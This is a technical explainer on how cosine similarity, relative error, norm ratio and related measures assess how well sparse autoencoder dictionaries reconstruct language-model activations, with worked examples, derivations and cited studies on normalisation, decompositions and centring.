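# Cosine similarity and relative error as measures of how well a sparse dictionary reconstructs activations

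## What is measured when a dictionary reconstructs an activation

Cosine similarity and relative error measure how closely one vector matches another. Researchers use both to judge sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a language model's internal state from a small number of learned directions. The rebuilt state never matches the original exactly, so anyone who draws conclusions from it needs to know how far off it is on different parts of the text, and whether the vector has the wrong direction or only the wrong length.

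A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of n numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. An activation, written x, is the vector at one layer for one token. Its width n is 768 in OpenAI's GPT-2 small and 2,304 in Google's Gemma 2 2B. The term also covers the output of a single attention or MLP block, which some dictionaries reconstruct instead of the residual stream.

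### The autoencoder and its dictionary

A single coordinate of x rarely corresponds to anything a person can name. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model stores far more concepts than it has coordinates by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few of them on any one input. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) start from this hypothesis and write an activation as a fixed vector plus a weighted sum of a few directions. They add that the decomposition could be useful even if the hypothesis is false.

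A sparse autoencoder computes such a sum in two steps. An encoder turns x into a list f of M feature strengths, where M is much larger than n, and a decoder turns f back into a vector of width n, the reconstruction x̂:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. Training usually fixes each column at length 1, so f_i is the distance that feature i moves the reconstruction along its direction. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. ReLU, the oldest choice, zeroes negative values, TopK keeps only the K largest, and JumpReLU zeroes everything below a threshold learned separately for each feature. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released JumpReLU dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million directions each for the Gemma 2 models.

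The decoder bias, b_dec, is the reconstruction an autoencoder returns when no feature fires, and active features add to it. Many training schemes also subtract b_dec from x before encoding. Since W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc equals W_enc x + (b_enc − W_enc b_dec), a developer can absorb the subtraction into the encoder bias after training, as Lieberum and colleagues did. Someone who loads those weights and subtracts b_dec again gives the encoder the wrong vector. This loading error makes the resulting cosine similarity a poor measure of the dictionary.

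Fidelity has a price, and L0 states it: the average number of active features per token. The training objective puts the two on one scale,

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_0$$

where ‖f‖₀ counts the non-zero entries of f and λ sets how many units of squared error one more active feature must save. Earlier autoencoders penalised the sum of the feature strengths instead of their count, which pushes the strengths down and shortens reconstructions. A dictionary that uses more features per token can nearly always reconstruct better, so a fidelity score without its L0 tells a reader little. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models at target L0 values from 10 to 150, and a cosine similarity of 0.95 would be a much better result at the lower end of that range than at the upper.

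Even a good score at a low L0 is limited evidence of a dictionary's quality. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely wide dictionary could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature by storing a direction for each activation, without teaching us anything. They treat the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as a necessary but insufficient test of a dictionary. Cosine similarity and relative error measure only fidelity.

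### Squared error and the fraction of variance explained

Training minimises squared error, so most papers report mean squared error (MSE), the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over tokens. The norm ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates.

Raw MSE values from two papers may not be comparable. The definition sums over the n coordinates and averages over tokens, but some code averages over both, which divides the result by n. On GPT-2 small, where n is 768, one person could report 76.8 and another 0.1 for the same dictionary on the same text. Two papers that both average over coordinates still divide by different numbers if their models differ in width.

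Units cause a second mismatch. Before training, Lieberum and colleagues divide all activations at a given layer by one fixed number, chosen so that the mean squared norm is 1. They do this because raw norms vary by orders of magnitude between layers, and a value of λ that suits one layer would otherwise fail at another. After training, they rescale the weights so that the dictionary works on raw activations. If activations at some layer have a root-mean-square length of 200, an MSE of 0.1 in training units is 4,000 in raw units, so the losses in a training log will differ from those in a fresh evaluation on raw activations by a factor of 40,000.

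The fraction of variance explained (FVE) removes both problems by dividing by a baseline:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum \|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

Both sums run over the same tokens, and x̄ is the mean activation. Any factor of n or change of units affects the numerator and denominator equally, so it cancels. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the dictionary does no better than always returning x̄. A dictionary that does worse than that scores below 0. Lieberum and colleagues report the complement, the fraction of variance unexplained. Some evaluation code computes a ratio for each token and averages the ratios, which gives a different number that is also called FVE.

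FVE is a single figure for a whole dataset, so it cannot show whether the error is concentrated in a few tokens or spread across all of them, or whether x̂ is too short or points in the wrong direction.

### Splicing: what the error does to the model

A different kind of test puts x̂ in place of x inside the running model and measures how the output changes. This is splicing. The usual yardstick is cross-entropy loss, which is the model's average surprise at the token that actually comes next. Lieberum and colleagues report the plain increase in that loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report loss recovered, which places the increase on a scale between two reference points:

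$$1 - \frac{CE(\hat{x}) - CE(x)}{CE(0) - CE(x)}$$

CE(x) is the loss of the unmodified model, CE(x̂) is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and CE(0) is the loss when a vector of zeros replaces it. The zero vector usually raises the loss so much that loss recovered tends to be high. For example, if the three losses are 2.0, 2.5 and 12.0, loss recovered is 95%, although the model is noticeably worse at predicting text with the reconstruction.

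Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. KL divergence compares the model's full next-token distribution before splicing, p, with the distribution afterwards, q. It is the sum over all tokens t of p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)), and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. McDougall and colleagues add KL divergence to the training loss when they fine-tune a few of their dictionaries, to steer them towards the directions that affect the model's predictions.

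The error in a reconstructed activation may not match the damage it does to the model's output. On Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues found roughly comparable fractions of unexplained variance for dictionaries on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, yet splicing in the reconstructions raised the loss consistently more at the residual stream. They conjecture that an attention or MLP output is only a small part of the stream, so a large relative error in it is a small error in the total, whereas every later layer depends on the stream itself. They saw a smaller mismatch when they applied dictionaries from the base model to its chat-tuned version, where the loss barely suffered but the unexplained variance was less reassuring. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, recommends treating reconstruction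 and preserved behaviour as separate endpoints, which these results support.

### The same error on a long vector and a short one

Activations tend to grow longer from layer to layer. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that the mean norm of the residual stream in a 46-layer Gemma model is about 940 at layer 0, 3,300 at layer 12, 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the last layer. An error vector of length 500 is more than half as long as the activation at layer 0, where little of the original can be relied on, but under 3% of its length at layer 31. The squared error is 250,000 at both layers. The relative error, ρ, distinguishes the two cases because it divides the length of the error by the length of x.

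*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports milder growth, by a factor of 4.3 across the layers analysed in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. Models also differ at a given depth. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), the streams of GPT-J and Pythia are between 4.8 and 20.1 times longer than that of a Llama model, depending on the layer. Raw squared error therefore cannot rank dictionaries across layers or models.

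Within one layer, activation size also varies between tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few coordinates can be as much as 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these large values appear in two fixed coordinates, and only at the starting token and the first full stop or line break. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the large activations in Qwen3-4B to a single layer. Before that layer, the first token's activation resembles the rest, and after it the residual stream carries the large vector to later layers. Lieberum and colleagues excluded the fixed prefix before each user message from their training data for the chat-tuned Gemma, partly because the prefix tokens have much larger norms.

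Ordinary tokens may differ far less in norm. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) covers seven models from four families, with 40 prompts per model, and finds that norms within each layer vary little relative to their mean. It concludes that tokens differ mainly in direction. The result concerns one layer at a time, so it doesn't conflict with norms growing across layers. It also doesn't rule out a few extreme tokens. Most norms probably fall in a narrow range, with a few far outside it, and those few can dominate any average of squared errors.

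### What the next block reads

The case for judging error relative to length has a second leg, which is the way transformers use their activations. In most of them a block never receives x itself. It receives a copy that the model has first brought to a standard size. The equations in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) for the Qwen-2.5 models show the pattern for attention:

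$$x_{mid} = x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x))$$

The MLP block then does the same with x_mid. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, divides every coordinate by the root mean square of all of them:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\,g_i, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_j x_j^2} = \frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{n}}$$

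The gains g_i are learned constants. Before the gains are applied, every output has length √n, whatever the length of the input. Multiplying x by any positive number multiplies RMS(x) by the same number, so the output does not change. If a dictionary returned exactly 0.8x, the normalized input to the next block would be the same as for x.

LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean coordinate from every coordinate and then divides by the standard deviation. Like RMSNorm, it ignores the length of x, but it also ignores any constant added to all coordinates. Leaving out the gains, LayerNorm maps both (3, 1, −1) and (7, 5, 3), which is larger by 4 in every coordinate, to (1.22, 0, −1.22). RMSNorm maps them to (1.57, 0.52, −0.52) and (1.33, 0.95, 0.57), so their last coordinates differ in sign. An error that shifts all coordinates equally therefore changes the input to a block behind RMSNorm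 but not to one behind LayerNorm. Subtracting the mean coordinate, a single number taken from one vector, is different from subtracting the mean activation x̄ in the FVE formula, which is a vector averaged over many tokens.

Length can still matter. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) explains that some models depart from the usual pattern. Gemma 2 normalises both the input and the output of each block, while OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 normalise only the outputs, so their blocks read the stream at its raw length. Even in the standard design, the model normalises a copy and leaves the stream itself unchanged. If 0.8x replaces x, the next attention block produces the same output a as before, but the stream then holds 0.8x + a instead of x + a. These two vectors generally point in different directions, so later blocks receive a different input even after normalisation. Measuring how much this harms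 a model's predictions requires experiments that alter length alone. The effect is more direct for a dictionary that reconstructs a block's output, because a reconstruction at 80% of the right length adds 20% too little to the stream.

Squared error does not distinguish errors in direction from errors in length. Suppose x has length 10. One dictionary returns a vector in exactly the right direction with length 8, and another returns a vector of length 10 turned by about 11.5 degrees. Both have a squared error of about 4, but if the next block normalises its input, the first error disappears and the second remains. Averaging over tokens also hides differences between positions. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction loss was close to zero on the first few tokens of a sequence and much higher after them. A useful set of measures has to assess direction and length separately for each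 activation.

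## Computing direction and size errors for one token

Three numbers describe how a reconstruction x̂ differs from an activation x at a single token. Cosine similarity, c, compares their directions, and the norm ratio, r, compares their lengths. Relative error, ρ, gives the size of the whole mismatch as a fraction of the original's length:

$$c = \frac{x\cdot\hat{x}}{\|x\|\,\|\hat{x}\|},\qquad r=\frac{\|\hat{x}\|}{\|x\|},\qquad \rho=\frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|}{\|x\|}$$

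The dot product x·x̂ of an activation x and its reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors gives c, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The length ratio r is ‖x̂‖/‖x‖, so r = 0.8 means the reconstruction is 80% as long as the activation. The relative error ρ is ‖x − x̂‖/‖x‖, so ρ = 0.2 means the error vector is a fifth as long as the activation. A perfect reconstruction has c = 1, r = 1 and ρ = 0.

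### How the three numbers fit together

Expanding the squared distance between two vectors gives

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2=\|x\|^2+\|\hat{x}\|^2-2\,x\cdot\hat{x}$$

By the definition of c, the dot product equals c‖x‖‖x̂‖. Substituting this and dividing everything by ‖x‖² leaves

$$\rho^2 = 1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

This is the law of cosines for a triangle whose sides are the activation, the reconstruction and the error. It holds in any number of dimensions because two vectors always lie in a common plane, which is also why two coordinates are enough for the examples here.

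Anyone who records c and r can recover ρ exactly. Recording c and ρ is less useful, because solving the equation for r gives two answers:

$$r = c \pm \sqrt{\rho^2-(1-c^2)}$$

For example, if the cosine c is 1 and the relative error ρ is 0.2, the reconstruction could be 20% too short or 20% too long. Logging only these two values may not be enough to tell which.

In Python, with one activation per row, the calculation is short:

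```python
x, xh = x.float(), x_hat.float()
nx, nh = x.norm(dim=-1), xh.norm(dim=-1)
c   = (x * xh).sum(-1) / (nx * nh)
r   = nh / nx
rho = (x - xh).norm(dim=-1) / nx
```

The first line converts to 32 bits to avoid two problems with the 16-bit formats that language models often run in. One format, bfloat16, has a gap of about 0.004 between neighbouring values just below 1, so a cosine of 0.99 becomes 0.988 and any cosine above about 0.998 becomes 1. The other common format, float16, cannot hold a number above 65,504, so the squared length of a vector can overflow once its norm passes 256. The last line computes ρ from the difference vector, which is safer than computing it from c and r because the latter subtracts nearly equal numbers when the error is small.

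Comparing `rho**2` with `1 + r**2 - 2*r*c` is a good check on the arithmetic, but it won't catch other errors, such as x̂ belonging to a different token or the encoder receiving the wrong input. The identity holds for any two vectors.

Multiplying x and x̂ by the same positive number changes none of the three measures. A dictionary therefore gets the same scores in training units as in raw units, although its MSE differs. Multiplying x̂ alone by a positive number changes r and ρ but not c. For example, if c = 0.95 and someone forgets to convert the reconstructions back to raw units, leaving them 200 times too short, c is still 0.95, but r is 0.005 and ρ is 0.995.

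Swapping x and x̂ also leaves cosine similarity unchanged, but it can change relative error, which is divided by the length of the original vector. Replacing a vector of length 10 with one of length 8 in the same direction gives ρ = 0.2, while replacing length 8 with length 10 gives ρ = 0.25. Subtracting a fixed vector from both x and x̂ generally changes c, r and ρ, so the choice of origin is a separate decision.

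### Three reconstructions with the same squared error

Take the activation x = (10, 0) and three candidate reconstructions. For (10, 2), the dot product with x is 100 and the lengths are 10 and √104 ≈ 10.198, so c = 100/101.98 ≈ 0.981 and r ≈ 1.020. The error vector is (0, −2), with squared length 4. The others follow in the same way:

| Reconstruction | Squared error | ρ | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
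| (8, 0) | 4.00 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| (10, 2) | 4.00 | 0.200 | 0.981 | 1.020 |
| (9.6, 1.96) | 4.00 | 0.200 | 0.980 | 0.980 |

Relative error separates these reconstructions no better than squared error does. The vector (8, 0) has the same direction as x but is 20% too short, while the other two have almost the right length and point about 11 degrees away from x. Cosine similarity clearly separates (8, 0) from the other two but barely separates (10, 2) from (9.6, 1.96). Those two differ more clearly in r, because (10, 2) is 2% longer than x and (9.6, 1.96) is 2% shorter.

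### Dividing the error between direction and size

The equation for ρ² splits into two non-negative parts in more than one way, so there is more than one correct answer to how much of ρ² comes from the wrong direction and how much from the wrong length.

The length-difference split starts from the gap between the two lengths:

$$\rho^2=(1-r)^2+2r(1-c)$$

The identity holds because its right-hand side expands to 1 − 2r + r² + 2r − 2rc, which simplifies to 1 + r² − 2rc. The term (1 − r)² is the error that would remain if x̂ kept its length but pointed exactly along x. The term 2r(1 − c) is the extra error from the angle. It equals r times the squared distance between x and x̂ after both are scaled to length 1, because two unit vectors with cosine c are a squared distance of 2(1 − c) apart.

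The rescaling split starts from the best that one could do by changing the length of x̂ and leaving its direction alone:

$$\rho^2=(1-c^2)+(r-c)^2$$

The proof is again an expansion. The sum equals 1 − c² + r² − 2rc + c², and the c² terms cancel. Multiplying x̂ by a number s changes r to sr and leaves c alone, so the squared relative error becomes (1 − c²) + (sr − c)². The first term doesn't depend on s, and the second is zero when s = c/r. The best rescaling therefore removes the scale error, (r − c)², and leaves the direction error, 1 − c².

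The two splits give different results when c and r are both 0.9. The total is ρ² = 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19. Under the length-difference split, 0.01 of this comes from size and 0.18 from direction. Under the rescaling split, all 0.19 comes from direction. Both are right, because the reconstruction is 10% shorter than the original, but stretching it to the original's length would raise ρ² to 0.20.

The length-difference split shows whether the reconstruction is as long as the original and how much any gap contributes to the error. This matters if something later in the model uses the length itself, as when a dictionary reconstructs the output of a block. The rescaling split shows how much of the error would disappear if the reconstruction were multiplied by the best number for that token, c/r. Because c/r varies from token to token, a single correction for the whole dataset will generally remove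 less error than the scale errors suggest. The relative reconstruction bias, γ, describes that shared correction.

Both splits can give a misleading measure of direction error. The direction part of the length-difference split, 2r(1 − c), shrinks as the reconstruction gets shorter. At an angle of 60 degrees, where c is 0.5, it equals 1.0 for a reconstruction as long as the activation and 0.1 for one a tenth as long, though both point the same way. Comparing two dictionaries on this term could therefore make the one with shorter outputs look more accurate in direction. The direction error of the rescaling split depends only on the angle, but squaring c discards its sign. A reconstruction with c = −0.9 points almost directly away from the activation but has the same direction error, 0.19, as one with c = 0.9, because the best rescaling then multiplies x̂ by a negative number. Negative cosines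 should be rare in a working dictionary, but they are easy to check for.

Audio research uses a third split. Le Roux, Wisdom and colleagues (2018), in *SDR*, studied how to score systems that extract one speaker's voice from a noisy recording. (SDR stands for signal-to-distortion ratio.) They project the estimate onto the true signal and divide the error into a part along the signal and a part at right angles to it. With the symbols used here, their split is

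$$\rho^2=(1-rc)^2+r^2(1-c^2)$$

Expanding it gives 1 − 2rc + r²c² + r² − r²c², which simplifies to 1 − 2rc + r², the law of cosines again. In the worked example, x lies on the first axis, so the two parts of the error are its two coordinates. The error of the reconstruction (10, 2) is entirely at right angles to x.

The three splits therefore have different ideas of the correct size. The size part vanishes at r = 1 in the length-difference split, at r = c in the rescaling split, and at r = 1/c in the projection split. For the three reconstructions of (10, 0), each with ρ² = 0.04, the size parts are:

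| Reconstruction | Length difference, (1 − r)² | Rescaling, (r − c)² | Projection, (1 − rc)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| (10, 2) | 0.0004 | 0.0015 | 0 |
| (9.6, 1.96) | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0016 |

All three splits agree exactly on (8, 0), where the direction is perfect, and differ very little on the other two examples. The choice of split hardly matters when the angle is small, but it matters a good deal for poor reconstructions. At c = r = 0.5, where ρ² is 0.75, the size part is 0.25 by length difference, 0 by rescaling and 0.56 by projection. A statement such as "a third of the error is a size error" therefore means little without the formula used.

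Forecasters met the same problem long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder. Rearranging the rescaling split gives

$$1-\rho^2 = c^2-(r-c)^2$$

The left side is the share of the activation's squared length that the reconstruction accounts for, compared with returning zero. The right side is c², the share it would account for at the best length, minus the loss from having a different length. Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, decomposed a squared-error score for forecasts in a similar way, with further terms for differences in means. They concluded that the squared correlation between forecast and outcome measures potential skill, not actual skill. Similarly, the squared cosine measures how good the reconstruction would be if it were rescaled to the best length.

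In hydrology, *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria* (Gupta, Kling and colleagues, 2009) splits the squared error of simulated river flow into a bias in the mean, a bias in variability and a correlation term, then proposes a new score that combines these components differently. According to *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric* (2026), many hydrologists still summarise model performance with squared error or a normalised form of it, despite repeated criticism.

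### Why the best reconstruction is too short

In the rescaling split, changing only the length of x̂ leaves the direction error unchanged, and the scale error (r − c)² is smallest when r = c. If x̂ points even slightly the wrong way, c is below 1, so the length that minimises squared error is shorter than the original. If c is negative, the best length is zero.

If x̂ points in a slightly different direction from x, it has a component along x and a component at right angles to x, which is entirely error. Scaling x̂ up increases both components. Once r exceeds c, the added error at right angles outweighs the improvement along x.

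Matching the norm exactly therefore raises squared error. Setting r = 1 in the law of cosines gives ρ² = 2(1 − c), compared with 1 − c² at the best length. Since 1 − c² = (1 − c)(1 + c), matching the norm multiplies the squared error by 2/(1 + c). The increase is about 5% at c = 0.9 and 33% at c = 0.5, and it approaches 100% as c falls towards 0. In the worked example, (9.6, 1.96) already has the best length for its direction, and stretching it to length 10 would raise ρ² from 0.0400 to 0.0404.

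Le Roux and colleagues give an example in which this effect is misleading. A recording mixes a voice with orthogonal noise of equal power, and the unprocessed mixture is used as the estimate of the voice. The mixture has √2 times the norm of the voice and a cosine of 0.707 with it, so ρ is 1. Halving the mixture's amplitude lowers the norm ratio to 0.707, equal to the cosine, and lowers ρ² to 0.5. This is a 3 dB improvement on the usual decibel scale, although the noise is as loud relative to the voice as before. They describe this kind of rescaling as a tempting mistake that artificially raises the score.

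They propose a scale-invariant score, c²/(1 − c²) in decibels, which doesn't change when the volume is halved. It contains the same information as the squared cosine. They acknowledge that it ignores errors in volume. Their second score adds a penalty for estimates that are too quiet. In the mixture example, it peaks at the right volume but falls only to −3 dB however loud the estimate becomes. Where it matters whether an estimate is too quiet or too loud, they suggest taking the lower of this second score and the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio. For a dictionary, reporting c and r separately is simpler.

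The same result holds for averages. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that an autoencoder whose outputs need no overall rescaling, but which still makes errors, must satisfy

$$\mathrm{mean}\,\|\hat{x}\|^2=\mathrm{mean}\,\|x\|^2-\mathrm{mean}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$$

The dictionary's reconstructions therefore have a smaller root-mean-square length than its inputs. If the mean squared error is 19% of the inputs' mean squared norm, the reconstructions should have 81% of that mean squared norm, or about 90% of the root-mean-square length.

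A norm ratio r below 1 is weak evidence of a fault. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) describes shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of feature strengths, as a bias that makes reconstructions shorter than their inputs. But any imperfect reconstruction is also shorter than its input at the length that minimizes its error, where r equals c, so it is more useful to compare r with c than with 1.

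The ratio also depends on which kind of length is used. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a "feature shrinkage ratio", which divides the ℓ1 magnitude of the reconstruction (the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates) by that of the original. For (8, 0) this ratio is 0.8, the same as r. For (9.6, 1.96) it is 11.56/10, or about 1.16, while r is 0.98. The reconstruction is therefore about 16% too long by ℓ1 magnitude but 2% too short by r, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

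### Reconstructions that are worse than zero

If a dictionary returns the zero vector, the error is the whole activation, so r = 0 and ρ = 1. The cosine is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. Many implementations add a small constant to the denominator and return 0, which looks like a right angle even though the zero vector has no direction. An exact zero vector can occur in a dictionary without a decoder bias but is unlikely in one with a bias. A careful evaluation counts these tokens separately.

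When ρ is above 1, the reconstruction is further from the activation than the zero vector is. By the law of cosines, this happens when 1 + r² − 2rc > 1, which simplifies to r > 2c for any non-zero reconstruction. A reconstruction in exactly the right direction can be up to twice the activation's length before zero is closer. At 60 degrees, a reconstruction of the same length as the activation is as far from it as zero is, and any longer one is further. At 90 degrees or more, every non-zero reconstruction is worse than zero.

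Large values occur in practice. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) trained a standard autoencoder on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with activations of width 4,096, and grouped tokens by the norm of the activation after subtracting the decoder bias. On the quarter with the largest norms, the reconstructions had 9.5 times the norm of their inputs. The norm of the error is at least the difference between the norms of the input and the reconstruction, so r = 9.5 implies that ρ is at least 8.5, whatever the reconstruction's direction.

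They trace the failure to how the encoder chooses features. A standard encoder scores each feature by its dot product with the activation, so a long activation raises the scores of features that match its direction poorly. These features fire strongly, and the decoder adds their directions to the output. When they replaced the dot product with a score based mostly on cosine similarity, the reconstructions of the same tokens had 0.55 times the input norm, which is too short but far less damaging.

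The autoencoder with the 9.5-fold reconstructions had an FVE of about 0.77 overall and −184 on the longest quarter. Naihin and Stambler explain that the second figure uses the variance within that quarter as its baseline, which is small. That doesn't fully reconcile the numbers. If every token in the longest quarter had an error at least 8.5 times its own length, the squared errors from that quarter alone would total at least 18 times the squared length of all the activations combined, and the overall FVE would be far below zero. The 9.5 may be an average inflated by a minority of tokens, or the figures may come from different samples. The 9.5-fold result is good evidence that reconstructions can be many times too long, but weaker evidence about how many tokens are affected.

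### Converting a cosine into an error

At a given cosine c, the smallest possible relative error is √(1 − c²), which occurs when r = c. The table below lists this minimum, the angle, and the relative error of a reconstruction with the same norm as the activation.

| c | Angle | Smallest possible ρ | ρ when r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 36.9° | 0.600 | 0.632 |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.436 | 0.447 |
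| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.312 | 0.316 |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 0.045 | 0.045 |

At a cosine of 0.95, the error vector is at least 31% as long as the activation, and at 0.99 it is still at least 14% as long. Cosines close to 1 can accompany substantial errors because, for small angles, the smallest relative error ρ is close to √(2(1 − c)). Halving this error therefore requires cutting 1 − c to about a quarter. Raising the cosine from 0.90 to 0.95 reduces the smallest error by 28%, while the smaller increase from 0.95 to 0.99 reduces it by 55%.

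Rounding a cosine near 1 can hide large differences in relative error. A cosine printed as 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, and the smallest possible relative error falls from 0.173 to 0.100 over that range. Two dictionaries with the same printed cosine could therefore differ by a factor of 1.7 in error. Printing the cosine to three decimal places, as 0.990, narrows the range of smallest errors to between 0.138 and 0.145. Printing one minus the cosine, or the angle, avoids the problem.

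A reconstruction can have a cosine well above chance and still be very poor. In 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B, two independent random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 would almost never occur by chance. Yet a reconstruction with that cosine has an error at least 95% as long as the activation.

A low relative error guarantees that a reconstruction has both a good direction and a good length, but a high cosine puts no upper limit on the error. For example, a vector with c = 1 and three times the right length has ρ = 2. If ρ is below 1, then c is at least √(1 − ρ²), and r lies between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ. For ρ = 0.2, the cosine is at least 0.980 and the length is within 20% of the original. Among the three reconstructions of (10, 0), (8, 0) has the lowest possible norm ratio at that error, and (9.6, 1.96) has the lowest possible cosine.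 If only one number can be reported for a token, ρ is more informative, but c and r are needed to tell whether the error is in direction or length.

The table applies to single tokens, and it can give impossible-looking results when someone applies it to averages. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a 2026 research log on autoencoders for three small Pythia models, gives the mean cosine and the mean relative error for dictionaries with eight active features per token. The means come from the same evaluation, at a middle layer of each model:

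| Model | Mean c | Mean ρ | √(1 − c²) from the mean c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.856 | 0.506 | 0.517 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.869 | 0.485 | 0.495 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.809 | 0.574 | 0.588 |

Every mean relative error is lower than the supposed minimum because the minimum in the table was calculated from the mean cosine, not because the measurements are wrong. Suppose one token has a cosine of 1 and another has 0.6, both at their best lengths. Their relative errors are 0 and 0.8, which average 0.4. Their mean cosine is 0.8, which converts to a relative error of 0.6. The curve √(1 − c²) bends downwards, so converting the mean cosine always gives at least as large a number as averaging the converted values. To get the correct minimum, each token's cosine has to be converted before averaging.

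## Choosing the origin from which angles and lengths are measured

Every length and angle so far is measured from zero, the point where all n coordinates are 0. Zero has no special status in a language model. If the activations at a layer lie close together and far from zero, they all point in nearly the same direction, and a reconstruction anywhere near them can have a high cosine similarity and a low relative error.

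### A constant output that scores 0.995

Suppose each activation is a sum x = m + d. The vector m is the same for every token and has length 10. The deviation d differs from token to token, has length 1, lies at right angles to m and averages to zero, so m is the mean activation. Now take a dictionary that ignores its input and always returns m. Its error on every token is d, so

$$c=\frac{10}{\sqrt{101}}\approx 0.995,\qquad \rho=\frac{1}{\sqrt{101}}\approx 0.100$$

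A real dictionary with these scores would look excellent, but this one carries no information about any token. Its FVE is 0.

The table compares three reconstructions of x = (10, 1, 0), with m along the first axis and d along the second. The centred columns are computed after subtracting m from both x and x̂. The FVE values are for a dictionary that does equally well on every token.

| Reconstruction | Raw c | Raw ρ | Centred c | Centred ρ | FVE |
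|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0), the mean | 0.995 | 0.100 | undefined | 1.00 | 0 |
| (10, 0.75, 0.433) | 0.999 | 0.050 | 0.866 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| (10, −1, 0) | 0.980 | 0.199 | −1.000 | 2.00 | −3 |

The reconstruction (10, −1, 0) exactly reverses the token-specific part of the activation but still has a raw cosine of 0.98. A reconstruction that explains three quarters of the variance has a raw cosine less than 0.004 higher than that of the constant output.

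Centring leaves the error vector alone, because subtracting m from both x and x̂ cancels in the difference. It only changes the length that divides the error:

$$\rho_{centred}=\rho\,\frac{\|x\|}{\|x-\bar{x}\|}$$

Here the factor is √101, or about 10. Even if the shared part were only three times as long as the deviation, rather than ten, the constant output would still have a cosine of 0.949.

### How much real activations have in common

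*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) averages the cosine over all pairs of activations from 44 short strings. Activations spread evenly in all directions would give an average near zero. The average is above zero in the residual streams of the four GPT-2 models, although in the two largest it starts small and grows over the first few layers. Attention outputs have a smaller shared component than the residual stream. Two larger open models, GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B, also have a substantial shared component.

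The average cosine between pairs of activations, A, determines how well a constant output can score. For a large sample, A is the squared length of the mean of the activations after each is scaled to length 1. A constant output pointing along that mean therefore has an average cosine of √A with the activations. If A is 0.5, a dictionary that gives the same output for every token can score 0.71, and if A is 0.9 it can score 0.95.

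Sometimes a few coordinates produce most of the cosine similarity. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) wrote the cosine as a sum with one term per coordinate and found that a small set of "rogue" dimensions dominates it for any two tokens. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports the same kind of dominance in text encoders. Removing these dimensions shows that they cause the gap between cosine and rank-based measures across nineteen encoders. Subtracting the mean fixes a rogue coordinate only if its value hardly changes from token to token, because a coordinate that varies widely also dominates the centred cosine.

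### Raw, minus the mean, or minus the decoder bias

The argument for using raw vectors, without subtracting the mean, is that the model computes with them. RMSNorm divides x by its length, not by its distance from the mean, so an error of 5% of ‖x‖ is still about 5% in the normalised input to the next block. For this reason, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained most of their dictionaries on activations taken just after the normalisation step. This also gives every token equal weight in training, whereas unnormalised activations would give more weight to tokens with longer vectors.

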